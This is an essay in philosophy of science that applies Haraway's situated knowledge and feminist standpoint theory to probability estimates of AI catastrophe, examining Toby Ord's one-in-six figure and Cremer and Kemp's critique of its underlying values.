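# Standpoint Epistemology and Situated Knowledge as a Critique of AI Catastrophe Forecasting

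## What standpoint theory says, and what a probability of AI catastrophe is

Many people who worry about artificial intelligence express the worry as a probability, such as a 10 or 50 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster from which humanity never recovers. One objection from feminist philosophy of science is that anyone who states such a number is judging from a particular social position while speaking as if from no position.

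The objection draws on two bodies of work. The historian of science Donna Haraway argued in *Situated Knowledges* (1988) that all knowledge comes from some bodily, social and technical position and is therefore partial. Standpoint theory, which feminist sociologists and philosophers developed from the 1970s onwards, adds that people low in a social order can sometimes understand it better than people at the top. Neither Haraway nor the founders of standpoint theory were writing about forecasts of AI catastrophe. Someone who applies their ideas to these forecasts could conclude that a wider range of people should help make and judge the estimates or, more drastically, that nobody should use them to guide decisions.

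### What the number refers to

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1, so someone who gives a catastrophe 0.1 must give its absence 0.9. Bayes' theorem determines how a credence should change in response to new evidence, but not what the starting credence, called the prior, should be.

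P(doom) is the informal name for the probability a person assigns to AI causing extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. The term began as half-joking shorthand among the rationalists, an online community with a long interest in AI risk. Newspapers picked it up in 2023, when the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio started to warn publicly about AI.

The meaning of "comparable" is already contentious. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, a risk is existential if the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", because a disaster that brings mass suffering across the world but leaves survivors does not qualify. But the word "potential" also makes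 the definition broad enough to include futures in which nobody dies but humanity permanently loses something. A forecaster needs a view about what humanity could have become to recognise such a future.

One person's probability of AI catastrophe can vary greatly depending on which event counts as the catastrophe. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who later headed research at the US AI Safety Institute, estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that humanity will have irreversibly spoiled its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of extinction at about 20 per cent, and either figure could be listed as his p(doom).

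Conditions matter as much. Arc, a magazine, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the odds of doom at 99.5 per cent and that his co-author Nate Soares puts them "above 95 percent". The book they wrote together argues that everyone will die *if* anyone builds an intelligence greater than the human kind. Leaving that "if" in or out changes the quantity, since

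P(doom) = P(somebody builds it) × P(doom, if somebody builds it).

Two people can agree that advanced AI, once built, carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and still give different values for p(doom). If one thinks it 90 per cent likely that advanced AI will be built this century and the other thinks it 25 per cent likely, their p(doom) figures are 18 per cent and 5 per cent. An interviewer who asks both for their p(doom) will record a disagreement about how dangerous the technology is, when they disagree only about how soon it will be built.

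Even if the event and the conditions are clear, the number still rests on judgement. An insurer can estimate the probability that a driver will crash this year by counting crashes among similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of similar past cases from which one can take a frequency. There is no agreed reference class for AI catastrophe. A forecaster can pick a stand-in, such as earlier dangerous technologies or earlier prophecies of the end of the world, but that choice determines much of the answer. Nor can anyone check a forecaster's record on the question, as they could for a weather forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on a hundred different days.

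In July 2023, Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20 per cent. His inputs included a 50 per cent chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than 50 per cent chance that AI systems, or people using them, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. The product of those two is more than 25 per cent, so something else went into his estimate. A year later, Hinton gave two figures. His own impression was that the chance was above 50 per cent, but his all-things-considered estimate, which allowed for other people's opinions, was 10 to 20 per cent. The difference depends on whose opinions he took into account and how much weight he gave them, so the people around a forecaster can affect the estimate.

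None of this makes the figures arbitrary. Bengio's inputs are the sort of thing one can argue with. But they are his.

### Haraway against the view from nowhere

Haraway's essay grew out of a commentary on a book by the philosopher Sandra Harding. It starts from a problem for feminist critics of science, who had found it useful to argue that scientific claims are shaped by their time and by power struggles among the people who make them. If that argument is pushed far enough, every claim becomes a move in a power game, and the critics have no account of the world to offer either. Haraway writes that she grew more nervous the further she got in describing this programme, and jokes that it had given feminists one more excuse for not learning any modern physics. She wanted to be able to say that every knower has a history and still keep "a no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real'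 world".

Haraway does so through the metaphor of eyesight. An eye belongs to a body in a particular place, and it picks up some things and misses others. She considers her dogs, which see colour poorly but have an enormous capacity for smell, and holds that cameras and space probes are selective in the same way. She criticises "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere", her name for presenting a view as though no body, instrument or interest had shaped it. One of her examples is the *National Geographic* centenary volume, which printed colour-enhanced pictures of the outer planets, reassembled from digital signals, so that readers could "experience" the moment of discovery. Haraway accepts that the probe detected real planets, but objects that readers cannot see the choices made in producing the pictures.

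Haraway writes that "only partial perspective promises objective vision" because she takes objectivity to mean being answerable for one's claims. She objects to claims that can't be traced to any particular position, and calls them irresponsible in the literal sense that nobody can hold their makers to account. When readers know where a claim comes from, they can ask what instruments the claimant used and what the claimant hoped to see.

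Haraway is equally critical of relativism, the view that every position is as good as any other. She argues that relativists also pretend to stand nowhere in particular. She calls relativism the "mirror twin" of the claim to see everything, and counts both as god tricks. Her criticism therefore applies to some people who might want to cite her on the AI figures, such as someone who says that 10 per cent is one group's story and 0.01 per cent another's, with nothing to choose between them.

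Haraway prefers to look from the positions of subjugated people, because they have a decent chance of spotting the god trick. But she says these positions are not "innocent", and that seeing from them takes at least as much skill as using the most advanced imaging equipment. Being a woman or a colonised person is not enough to see critically, so she does not give authority to whoever is worst off.

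In the essay, Haraway warns against "holisms built out of summing and subsuming parts". She hoped that people with partial views would argue with and learn from one another, so it is doubtful that she would accept a p(doom) made by polling many kinds of people and averaging their answers, since the average is a new number that belongs to no one in particular. But she also writes, "Only the god trick is forbidden." She does warn that rational knowledge should not pretend to be fully formalisable, but this warning is for anyone who takes a formal result for the whole truth, and it leaves room for a person to use numbers and say where they came from.

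### Three theses that come apart

Haraway shares the aim of standpoint theory but keeps some distance from the theory itself. She writes that there can be no single feminist standpoint because the map has too many dimensions. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, gives the usual account of the theory's origins, which starts with Hegel's reflections on what one can learn about master and slave from the slave's life. Next came the Marxist idea that workers can come to understand capitalism in a way that owners do not. In the 1970s several feminist thinkers independently applied this idea to the relations between women and men. Their theory contains three claims, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others.

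The mildest claim is that knowledge is situated. Wylie (2003) writes in *Why Standpoint Matters* that social location "systematically shapes and limits what we know". By location she means a person's place in a system of power, which affects the work they do, the material conditions they live in and the concepts available to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* borrows an example from Terri Elliot, in which a person who walks up to a building sees the entrance, while a person in a wheelchair sees a flight of stairs and no ramp. Both are right about the building, but only the second is likely to ask who designed it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* notes that feminist epistemologists do not think "2+2=4" is gendered knowledge.

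People most often misread the claim that a standpoint is an achievement. A social position gives a person a perspective, but a standpoint is a critical understanding that a group reaches together by reflecting on its position and, for most of these writers, by struggling politically to change it. Hartsock argued in *The Feminist Standpoint* (1983, reprinted 2020) that one could begin to construct a feminist standpoint, though not complete it, from the structure of women's work as mothers and providers of subsistence. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins explains that position alone is not enough because stereotypes of Black women, such as the faithful and obedient servant, affect how everyone thinks, including Black women, who have to work to free themselves from them. Collins also described the "outsider within", such as the Black woman academic who knows the university both as a member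 and as someone not fully accepted there. The sociologist Dorothy Smith found something similar among women in her own discipline, who had to move between concepts that men had drawn from men's lives and a domestic life those concepts did not fit.

Because a standpoint is an achievement, outsiders can acquire one. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) makes this point and adds that outsiders must take part in inquiry with members of the group. Reading a summary of the members' views is not enough.

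The boldest claim is that some standpoints carry an epistemic advantage, meaning that they give better access to knowledge on some subjects. Smith's argument about care work is the standard illustration. Women do most of the work of looking after bodies and the places where bodies live. This frees men in ruling groups to spend their days on abstractions, and the better the women do the work, the more it looks to those men like nature rather than work. Anyone who begins from the women's lives will ask why this work falls to women and what it does to the economy and the state. Harding insists that anyone can begin there. She also insists that the questions come from marginal lives, though the answers may lie elsewhere, for example in the decisions of policymakers at the centre.

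According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a standpoint theory should specify, among other things, its scope, meaning the subjects on which it claims an epistemic advantage. Limited claims are uncontroversial. For example, car mechanics know better than car owners what is wrong with the car. Standpoint theorists usually claim an advantage on politically contested matters connected with a group's own subordination. Wylie, who rejects any automatic privilege for the oppressed, says it is always an open question which features of a person's location matter to a particular inquiry.

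For p(doom), this is where much of the difficulty lies. The probability that AI will kill everyone is not obviously a fact about anyone's subordination. Parts of it may be close to one, though. A person whom an automated system has wrongly cut off from welfare payments may know a good deal about how institutions respond when somebody tells them the machine is failing, and that is relevant to whether a society would catch a dangerous system in time. The same person has no evident advantage on whether a training method will give a model the goals its developers intended. So a standpoint theorist would have to go through the estimate piece by piece. (Critics also ask how anyone could rank standpoints at all without a neutral place to rank them from, a worry that applies well beyond AI.)

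### Strong objectivity

Harding's own contribution is strong objectivity, the demand that inquirers examine their own position and assumptions as closely as they examine the evidence. She reached it by asking why so much respectable biology and social science had turned out sexist. Some feminist scientists answered that their colleagues had been careless and that stricter use of ordinary methods would fix the problem. Harding thinks that is only part of the answer. Ordinary methods are fairly good at removing one researcher's bias, because others do not share it and will object, but they are bad at removing an assumption that the whole research community holds, which nobody is in a position to challenge. She therefore considers conventional objectivity too weak. In the later article *Strong objectivity*, Harding (1995) went further and argued that the ideal of neutrality can itself get in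 the way when distorting interests helped to shape the research. She also conceded that standpoint approaches have limitations.

Archaeology offers an example from outside AI. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, Wylie and Nelson examined what happened when archaeologists brought questions about gender to the study of netting, basketry and skeletal remains. These archaeologists widened the range of evidence they used, which led the field to re-examine established hypotheses. Even a sceptic of feminist theory could recognise the wider evidence as an ordinary scientific gain.

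Harding's point about shared assumptions has a statistical counterpart. Each forecaster's estimate can be modeled as *t + s + e*, where *t* is the figure that all the evidence would support, *s* is an error that everyone in the group shares, and *e* is the forecaster's own error. If the individual errors are independent, averaging ten estimates shrinks the error from *e* to about a third of its typical size but leaves *s* unchanged. Averaging a hundred forecasters from the same milieu would not reduce *s* either, and their close agreement might look like a reason for confidence. The only remedy is to bring in people who do not share the error, or to get the group to notice it.

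### The argument against the forecasts

With these pieces in place, the critique of AI forecasting runs as follows.

1. Numerical estimates of AI catastrophe rest on judgement, because no agreed reference class exists from which to take a frequency.
2. On a question like this, people's judgement varies with their social position.
3. The people whose estimates circulate share a narrow range of social positions.
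4. Those who publish and repeat the estimates present them without the positions they come from.

It follows that readers receive a partial view as though it were a view from nowhere, which is Haraway's god trick.

Few forecasters would dispute that the estimates rest on judgement, but it is much harder to show that judgement varies with social position. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and they are about as alike in gender, profession, eminence and generation as any three people in this debate. Yet in 2024 LeCun put the risk below 0.01 per cent, at most a two-thousandth of Bengio's figure. Differences in the sort of social position that standpoint theorists write about do not explain this gap. A defender of the critique could reply that Harding is interested in what a community takes for granted, and that three colleagues can disagree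 sharply over an answer while taking the same question for granted. That seems right as far as it goes, but it means the critic cannot rely on the numbers alone and has to name the shared assumption and show that it makes a difference.

The claim that the numbers come without their positions has a similar gap. A credence is by definition a particular person's, and most p(doom) figures are quoted with a famous name attached. The god-trick charge fits a named person's credence rather badly, but it fits much better when an official or a journalist writes that "experts" put the risk at 10 per cent and leaves out the names, the event and the conditions. Harding would say that, even when a forecaster is named, readers cannot learn from the name what the forecaster and his colleagues assume in common.

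Whether the forecasters come from a narrow range of positions can be checked by counting, though the result depends on whose estimates one includes. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes the charge more bluntly, saying that the story of a coming superintelligence emerged from "particular corridors of power" and that the people telling it most loudly are the ones building the systems.

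### Who makes the argument

The numbered version of the argument above is a reconstruction. Scholars who explicitly apply standpoint theory to AI have mostly had other targets. *Abstracted Away* (2026) draws on Haraway and the standpoint theorists to analyse why some researchers feel out of place in AI research communities, using the researchers' own experience as evidence. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* uses the theory to argue that when the people who shape AI systems are too alike, critically important standpoints are missing. *Feminist epistemology for machine learning systems design* (2023) is about design, and *Rebuilding Trust* (2021), from the group Queer in AI, criticizes the idea of knowledge built into AI research.

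Others make a similar complaint about predictions without relying on standpoint theory. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) attributes bold claims about AI to vague core concepts, the worldviews of people with a stake in the field, and opportunism. The researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have raised a related concern about the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six.

The literature is thin. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found plenty of criticism of the whole existential-risk discussion in the media, including from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who asked in June 2023 how much serious attention such worries deserve. It found hardly any scholarly work that rigorously develops the opposing position. Scholarship that does so using feminist epistemology can only be a fraction of that.

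### What each conclusion still needs

Suppose the four premises are true. Neither of the two conclusions that people might draw follows from them yet.

The participation conclusion is that institutions can keep the estimates if more kinds of people help to make and judge them. To get there a critic needs a further premise:

5a. People from the missing positions know things, or would ask questions, that bear on the probability of AI catastrophe, and forecasters' methods can incorporate these contributions.

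Adding newcomers can fail to improve a forecast in two ways. If their knowledge concerns only harms unrelated to catastrophe, including them might be fair, and a good idea for other reasons, without improving the estimate. And if a forecasting exercise asks them only for a percentage, it may discard what they had to contribute, because Harding expects the gain to come from their questions.

The rejection conclusion is that numerical estimates of AI catastrophe should not guide decisions, whoever makes them. Its extra premise is stronger:

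5b. No widening of participation would make the estimates good enough to guide decisions better than deciding without them.

Harding writes that all knowledge claims "bear the fingerprints of the communities that produce them", and she includes the findings of feminist research. If being situated were enough to disqualify a probability, it would disqualify every knowledge claim, including her own theory. So a rejectionist has to show a more serious fault in these particular estimates.

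One candidate is the spread of forecasters' estimates. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of size *L*, then on the simplest reckoning it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than *C/L*. If the loss is a hundred times the cost, the threshold is 1 per cent. Forecasters at 5 per cent and 20 per cent then agree about what to do despite their different estimates, so nobody needs to settle which of them is better placed to judge. A forecaster at 0.01 per cent disagrees with both about whether to take the precaution. When estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, and the forecasters could learn nothing from one another that would bring them together, the decision depends on whom the government happened to ask. The case for rejection is strongest there, and much weaker for cheap precautions, where the threshold is low enough that almost every forecaster's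 estimate is above it.

Anyone who rejects these probabilities also has to say what should replace them. An official who ignores them still has to decide how seriously to take the danger. The official makes that judgement from a social position too, and leaves less on paper for an outsider to challenge. The best reply is probably that readers defer to "10 per cent" as they never would to "I am rather worried", so the number gives a private judgement unearned authority. That claim about how people react to figures could be tested.

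## Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate and the objection of Cremer and Kemp

Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, made one of the most influential estimates of this kind. He helped start effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. In *The Precipice* (2020) he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six, and he attributed more than half of it to AI. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked in the same field, objected that such figures rest on values few people hold. The standpoint argument needs a definite way in which a person's social position could change the number, and their objection offers one.

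### Where the one in six comes from

The book breaks the total down by cause. Robert Wiblin went through these causes with Ord in a podcast episode, which Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*.

| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| AI with goals that conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
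| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Everything else | about 1 in 30 to 1 in 20 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

*Critical review of The Precipice* notes that AI accounts for roughly ten of the seventeen percentage points in Ord's estimate. The four natural causes together account for about 0.02 percentage points.

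Ord can use our species' survival for about 2,000 centuries to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes. If that risk were 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. The real risk must be much smaller, and Ord concludes that it is below one in 2,000 per century. Somebody with quite different values could do the same calculation and get the same answer.

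No such record exists for AI, so Ord splits the question in two. He thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and about a 20 per cent chance that, if they do, humanity will lose control of its future:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Ord takes the second possibility seriously because humans owe their control over the future to their intelligence and ability to work together. Blackbirds and orangutans have no such control, and a more intelligent system could put us in their position. That is a good reason to think the risk isn't tiny, but not a reason to prefer 20 per cent to 5 or 50. He admits in the book that AI is the most speculative of the major risks he describes.

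Ord told Wiblin that he tries to give scientific figures when he discusses each risk in detail, and that he kept his own "subjective estimates" to the table. He thought it would have been almost irresponsible to spend a whole book calling these risks serious without telling readers whether he meant one in a million, which might still justify wearing a seatbelt, or something far higher. He doesn't claim that his arguments compel anyone to accept the figures. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes the book's warning that the figures are neither precise nor "completely objective" and that readers should treat them only as a rough guide to the order of magnitude.

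If the AI figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, it covers a range of about 3 to 30 per cent. With the other causes unchanged, the total could then be anywhere from about one in ten to more than one in three, so "one in six" sounds much more exact than it is.

The total also depends on a forecast about politics. Ord thinks the chance of catastrophe would be about one in three if people kept mostly ignoring these risks. He halves it because he expects near misses, and the arguments of people who are already worried, to make the world act. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which we will probably remove. The halving therefore depends on his judgement about how societies respond to warnings, a subject on which a moral philosopher has no special authority.

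Ord reviewed his estimates in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while the changes in pandemics and AI were mixed. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had moved that far.

His reasons for worrying about AI had changed, though. In the book he had concentrated on agents that pursue a goal against all opposition, as game-playing systems did. He now said that this scenario did not directly apply to language models, which are not inherently agents and have absorbed a great deal about human values from human writing. He weighed this against the new race between the largest technology companies. Perhaps these changes roughly cancel out, but a reader who saw only "one in ten" could not tell that the argument for it had changed.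 *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, a more recent interview with Ord in The Generalist, still gives the total as roughly one in six.

People outside the field often misstated what Ord's estimate covers. His total includes both extinction and an irrevocable collapse of civilisation, and he dates the catastrophe from the moment when humanity can no longer recover, even if the deaths come centuries later. The headline of Stern (2023), *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, mentions only extinction, although the article uses the correct term. indy100's headline, *Scientists warn humanity has a '1 in 6' change of dying out*, does the same and also attributes one philosopher's estimate to scientists, but the article calls the figures personal. Even Wiblin, who says he owes his career to Ord, introduced the table as a list of chances of human extinction, and Ord had to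 explain that it covered more.

### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that this confusion is one result of a bad definition. Cremer was then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, so they were criticising their own field. The paper reappeared almost verbatim as a book chapter, Cremer and Kemp (2024).

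Cremer and Kemp criticize a cluster of ideas they call the techno-utopian approach. They trace it to Bostrom's early papers and find it in most of the widely read books on existential risk, including Ord's. It has three pillars. Transhumanism is the view that there is value in going beyond present human biology, such as through greatly extended lives or enhanced minds. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, so adding happy people makes the world better. Strong longtermism is the view that, in at least some situations, we ought to do whatever we expect to have the best effect on the very distant future.

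Someone who holds all three will think that the future could contain an enormous number of happy, enhanced beings, that losing this future would be the catastrophe, and that preventing it matters more than almost anything else. Cremer and Kemp allow that some publications do not explicitly support every part of the approach, but they find much of it in the most widely read ones. They offer it as an ideal type, much as people talk about capitalism in general while knowing that Sweden and the United States differ.

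The values are clearest in Bostrom's 2013 list of existential catastrophes. Besides extinction, he includes any future in which humanity never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that, by this definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if humans lived sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Most people would surely find it odd to put that future in the same category as everyone dying in a nuclear war next year.

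Ord more cautiously defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and he leaves open what that potential is. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what to do with the future. Cremer and Kemp reply that this order doesn't work, because we need some idea of our potential before we can tell what threatens it. They concede that certain outcomes, such as a nuclear winter, would appal nearly everybody. Beyond such cases, people soon disagree. Ord warns of "desired dystopias", in which people choose a bad future because an ideology or manipulation has corrupted their judgement, but one of his examples is a society that completely renounces further technological progress, which many people would not call a dystopia.

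On this point they prefer Bostrom, who at least states his values, so a reader can discount them. A writer who uses an abstract definition can bring in the same values without noticing.

### How a definition changes a number

People who agree on how likely each outcome is can still report different levels of existential risk, because they differ on which outcomes count as existential catastrophes. Suppose three people agree that, over the next century, there is a 2 per cent chance that humans will die out, a further 4 per cent chance that machines will rule over people permanently, and a further 5 per cent chance that technological growth will stop for good. The first person follows Bostrom's list, counts all three outcomes and reports 11 per cent. The second doesn't consider an end to growth catastrophic and reports 6 per cent. The third counts only extinction and reports 2 per cent.

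They already agree on every fact and every probability but disagree about which futures are terrible, so no evidence about AI would settle the matter.

The difference can also reverse a recommendation. Suppose a government is considering a permanent ban on advanced AI, and all three agree that the ban would cut the chance of extinction to 1 per cent and the chance of machine rule to 2 per cent, but raise the chance of a lasting halt to 9 per cent.

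| What counts as a catastrophe | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, machine rule or a halt to growth | 11% | 12% |
| Extinction or machine rule | 6% | 3% |
| Extinction only | 2% | 1% |

The first person will tell the government that the ban increases existential risk. The other two will say that it halves the risk. An official who hears only the first answer has no way of knowing that it depends on an opinion about stagnation. (The first person could avoid this by weighting the outcomes according to how bad they are, but a single total for existential risk leaves the weights out.)

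This is the best part of Cremer and Kemp's case, because here a forecaster's moral outlook, which may well vary with their background, changes the percentage they estimate. This can happen even if the forecaster is neither biased nor careless.

The most eccentric part of the techno-utopian definition, which counts a halt to technological growth as a catastrophe, probably has little effect on Ord's AI estimate. His 10 per cent is the chance that humanity loses control of its future to something more intelligent, "in a negative way", and doesn't include stagnation. If stagnation appears anywhere in his table, it must be under "everything else", which contributes 3 to 5 of the 17 percentage points. Counting only extinction would exclude futures in which people survive under machine rule, but most people, whatever they think of transhumanism, would probably consider permanent subjection to machines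 a catastrophe. The definition might affect Ord's advice much more. Cremer and Kemp complain that he recommends research on making AI safe when he could have recommended delaying or stopping AI development.

The definition can also lower a risk estimate. Bostrom writes about the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", a phrase that could cover enhanced descendants who replace us. On a strict reading, a future in which the last human dies but worthy successors carry on might not be an existential catastrophe.

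Different definitions account for the gap between Christiano's figures for a spoiled future and for extinction, but they are unlikely to account for the two-thousandfold gap between the estimates of Bengio and LeCun, who also disagree about what AI systems will be able to do.

### Who holds these values

Cremer and Kemp claim that the techno-utopian vision is probably rare among the world's population. Their evidence is uneven. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism, so total utilitarians must be fewer still. For transhumanism they rely on a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were male and the median age was between 30 and 33. They add that most people in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that much of its money comes from a few very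 rich people. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by two billionaires, had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of that work concerned existential risk.

The figure of 90 per cent is striking, but it is weak evidence. It describes only the people who answered one association's survey, thirteen years before Ord's book came out, and it covers only one of the three pillars. The sex and age of a view's supporters also do not show how many other people would accept it if it were explained to them, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows this. To connect the survey to the forecasts, a researcher would have to ask forecasters about their moral views and check whether their probabilities vary with those views.

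The information on jobs and funding is more relevant because it concerns the people who produce and pay for this work. It supports the premise that forecasters, at least in Ord's part of the debate, come from a narrow range of social positions, but it doesn't show that those positions distort their estimates. Cremer and Kemp worked at the same two universities and reached nearly opposite conclusions about the field, so where people work cannot fully determine what they think.

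Cremer and Kemp argue that it is risky to let one small group's moral theory decide which dangers count, because philosophers have not settled which theory is correct and decisions about extinction affect everybody. They do not argue that the view is false because it is unusual, and they write that representativeness "says nothing about whether its philosophical pillars are wrong or right". A committed total utilitarian could agree with their argument.

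### Between participation and rejection

Of Cremer and Kemp's objections, the one about quantification itself is closest to Haraway's critique of the god trick. They accept that one in six succeeded as communication, but they see no way to check its accuracy and doubt that Ord's method justifies the scientific credibility lay readers give a number. They warn that personal intuitions and unusual moral preferences can be "made to appear objective by numbers".

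This complaint is a little harsh on Ord, who plainly labels the figures as his own, but it describes quite well how newspapers reported them, as with the "scientists" in the indy100 headline. People with very different politics make the same complaint. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two self-described "long-standing proponents of technological progress", calls for closer scrutiny of the assumptions behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk".

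Cremer and Kemp do not conclude that people should stop estimating. They say risk analysis will always be partly subjective and value-laden, but researchers can make it more objective by defining terms precisely, stating their assumptions and, where possible, keeping the ethics separate. They want scientists to study how likely extinction and global catastrophes are, and a different kind of inquiry to address why extinction would be bad and which societies are desirable. Researchers could still estimate the probability of extinction under this approach, although some philosophers think that even a well-defined credence involves value judgments.

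A recent example suggests that precise definitions are useful. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Harford also reports on a project in which AI systems, used as forecasters, put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5 per cent. These estimates conflict, even though they concern different events and deadlines. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it will have killed a billion people by 2050, so the second probability ought to be at least as large as the first (assuming that "a billion" means a billion or more). Clarifying the terms shows that the two sides disagree about the facts, and they can then start looking for the source of the disagreement.

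Cremer and Kemp come close to rejecting one use of the numbers, the calculation of expected value. Bostrom has argued from the expected size of the future, which is the number of possible people multiplied by the chance that they will exist. If there is a 1 per cent chance of 10^54 future people, the expected number is 10^52. Reducing the risk of losing them by one part in 10^20 would then be worth 10^32 lives, far more than the number of people now alive. With so much at stake, the probability needed to make a precaution worth taking is so near zero that even LeCun's 0.01 per cent is far above it. Cremer and Kemp consider expected value unfit for estimating, in practice, how human actions affect the value of the long-term future. They suggest that the field might ignore risks that fall below some threshold of plausibility. Their objections rule out this kind of calculation but leave the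 estimates available for others.

Cremer and Kemp's main remedy is democratic: more varied researchers, surveys of what the public values, and assemblies of ordinary citizens who deliberate over policy recommendations before governments adopt them. They defend wider participation on factual as well as moral grounds. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed in a 2004 model that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones, and the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who extended the idea to democracies.

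Hong and Page's result probably does not carry over to the probability of AI catastrophe. In their model, everyone can recognise a better solution once somebody finds it, but nobody can recognise in the same way whether 10 per cent or 2 per cent is the better estimate. Most of Cremer and Kemp's other evidence, such as the finding that democracies prevent famines, concerns the choice of good policies. It supports letting the public decide what counts as a catastrophe and which risks to run, but gives less reason to expect that public participation would make forecasts more accurate.

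Ord's halving of the risk may be an exception. Someone who has spent years trying to get an agency to admit a mistake could have better evidence than he does about whether governments will act on a near miss. His own later evidence was mixed. In *The Precipice Revisited* he called Covid a warning shot that prompted a weaker response than he expected, with disappointingly little spending on defence against future pandemics, but he was impressed by how fast governments had taken up the risks of AI.

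Cremer and Kemp do not cite Haraway, Harding or any other standpoint theorist in the chapter or its 190 notes, and they do not use the vocabulary of situated knowledge. Some of what they say is close to Harding's strong objectivity, especially their demand that researchers disclose the values behind a definition. When Ord writes that "we" will have time to think once humanity is safe, they ask who "we" is, as Haraway might have done.

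Cremer and Kemp still reason differently from standpoint theorists. They want the field to reflect humanity as a whole, with everyone having equal power in the decisions. Standpoint theorists would start from the lives of people at the bottom, because they expect better questions to come from there. A perfectly representative assembly would give those people only their share of the seats. The paper is therefore best read as an independent argument that reaches a similar conclusion about participation, and citing it as standpoint theory applied to p(doom) adds something that Cremer and Kemp left out.

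### Replies from effective altruists

When the paper appeared, Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion board, that it had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. She said some of them were senior scholars who tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared offending the field's funders, though she did not know whether that fear was justified. This is one side's account, and it names nobody. If it is accurate, it shows how a community's shared assumption could go unchallenged even when some members privately doubt it. But the paper did come out, and William MacAskill, who started the movement with Ord, replied by offering to help fund more such criticism.

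One substantive reply was that a group of researchers can specialise in one moral outlook without harm, as long as other groups are free to work from theirs. Nobody expects a department of Marxist historians, for example, to represent the general public.

That reply would be good if the other groups existed and officials listened to them as well. Cremer and Kemp found that the few rival frameworks did not offer another definition of existential risk. By their count in May 2021, two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations between them, against 24 for one of the main alternatives (which dated only from 2018, so the comparison favors Bostrom). Meanwhile, Ord was co-writing policy advice for the British government, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson was quoting him. Specialists with that much access supply the public's definition of catastrophe whether they mean to or not. Still, the reply affects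 the choice of remedy. If the problem is a lack of competition, funders could pay for rival groups, and there would be less need to change the membership of this one.

The second reply was that democratic control over funding would miss neglected causes. Effective altruists look for problems that most people overlook. A majority vote would tend to send the money back to problems that are already popular, and future generations could not take part in it.

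Ord's account of the past few years gives this some support. Elected governments were responsible for the weak spending after Covid, even though the pandemic had just upended daily life in their countries. But his other examples count against it. The MacArthur Foundation, a private donor, had supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. When it withdrew, funding collapsed and nuclear experts had to change careers. The best case of humanity dealing with an extinction risk also came through an elected legislature. Scientists took the danger of asteroids to the US Congress, won support from both parties for a search programme, and have since found about 95 per cent of the asteroids between one and ten kilometres across.

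The reply also doesn't address most of the paper. Cremer did call, on the forum, for bottom-up control over how the movement distributes its money, and the reply answers that fairly. But in the paper, she and Kemp ask that citizens judge the policies the field recommends. A foundation could keep funding research that no majority would vote for and still have to show a citizens' assembly, before anyone acted on its probability estimates, which futures it had counted as catastrophes.

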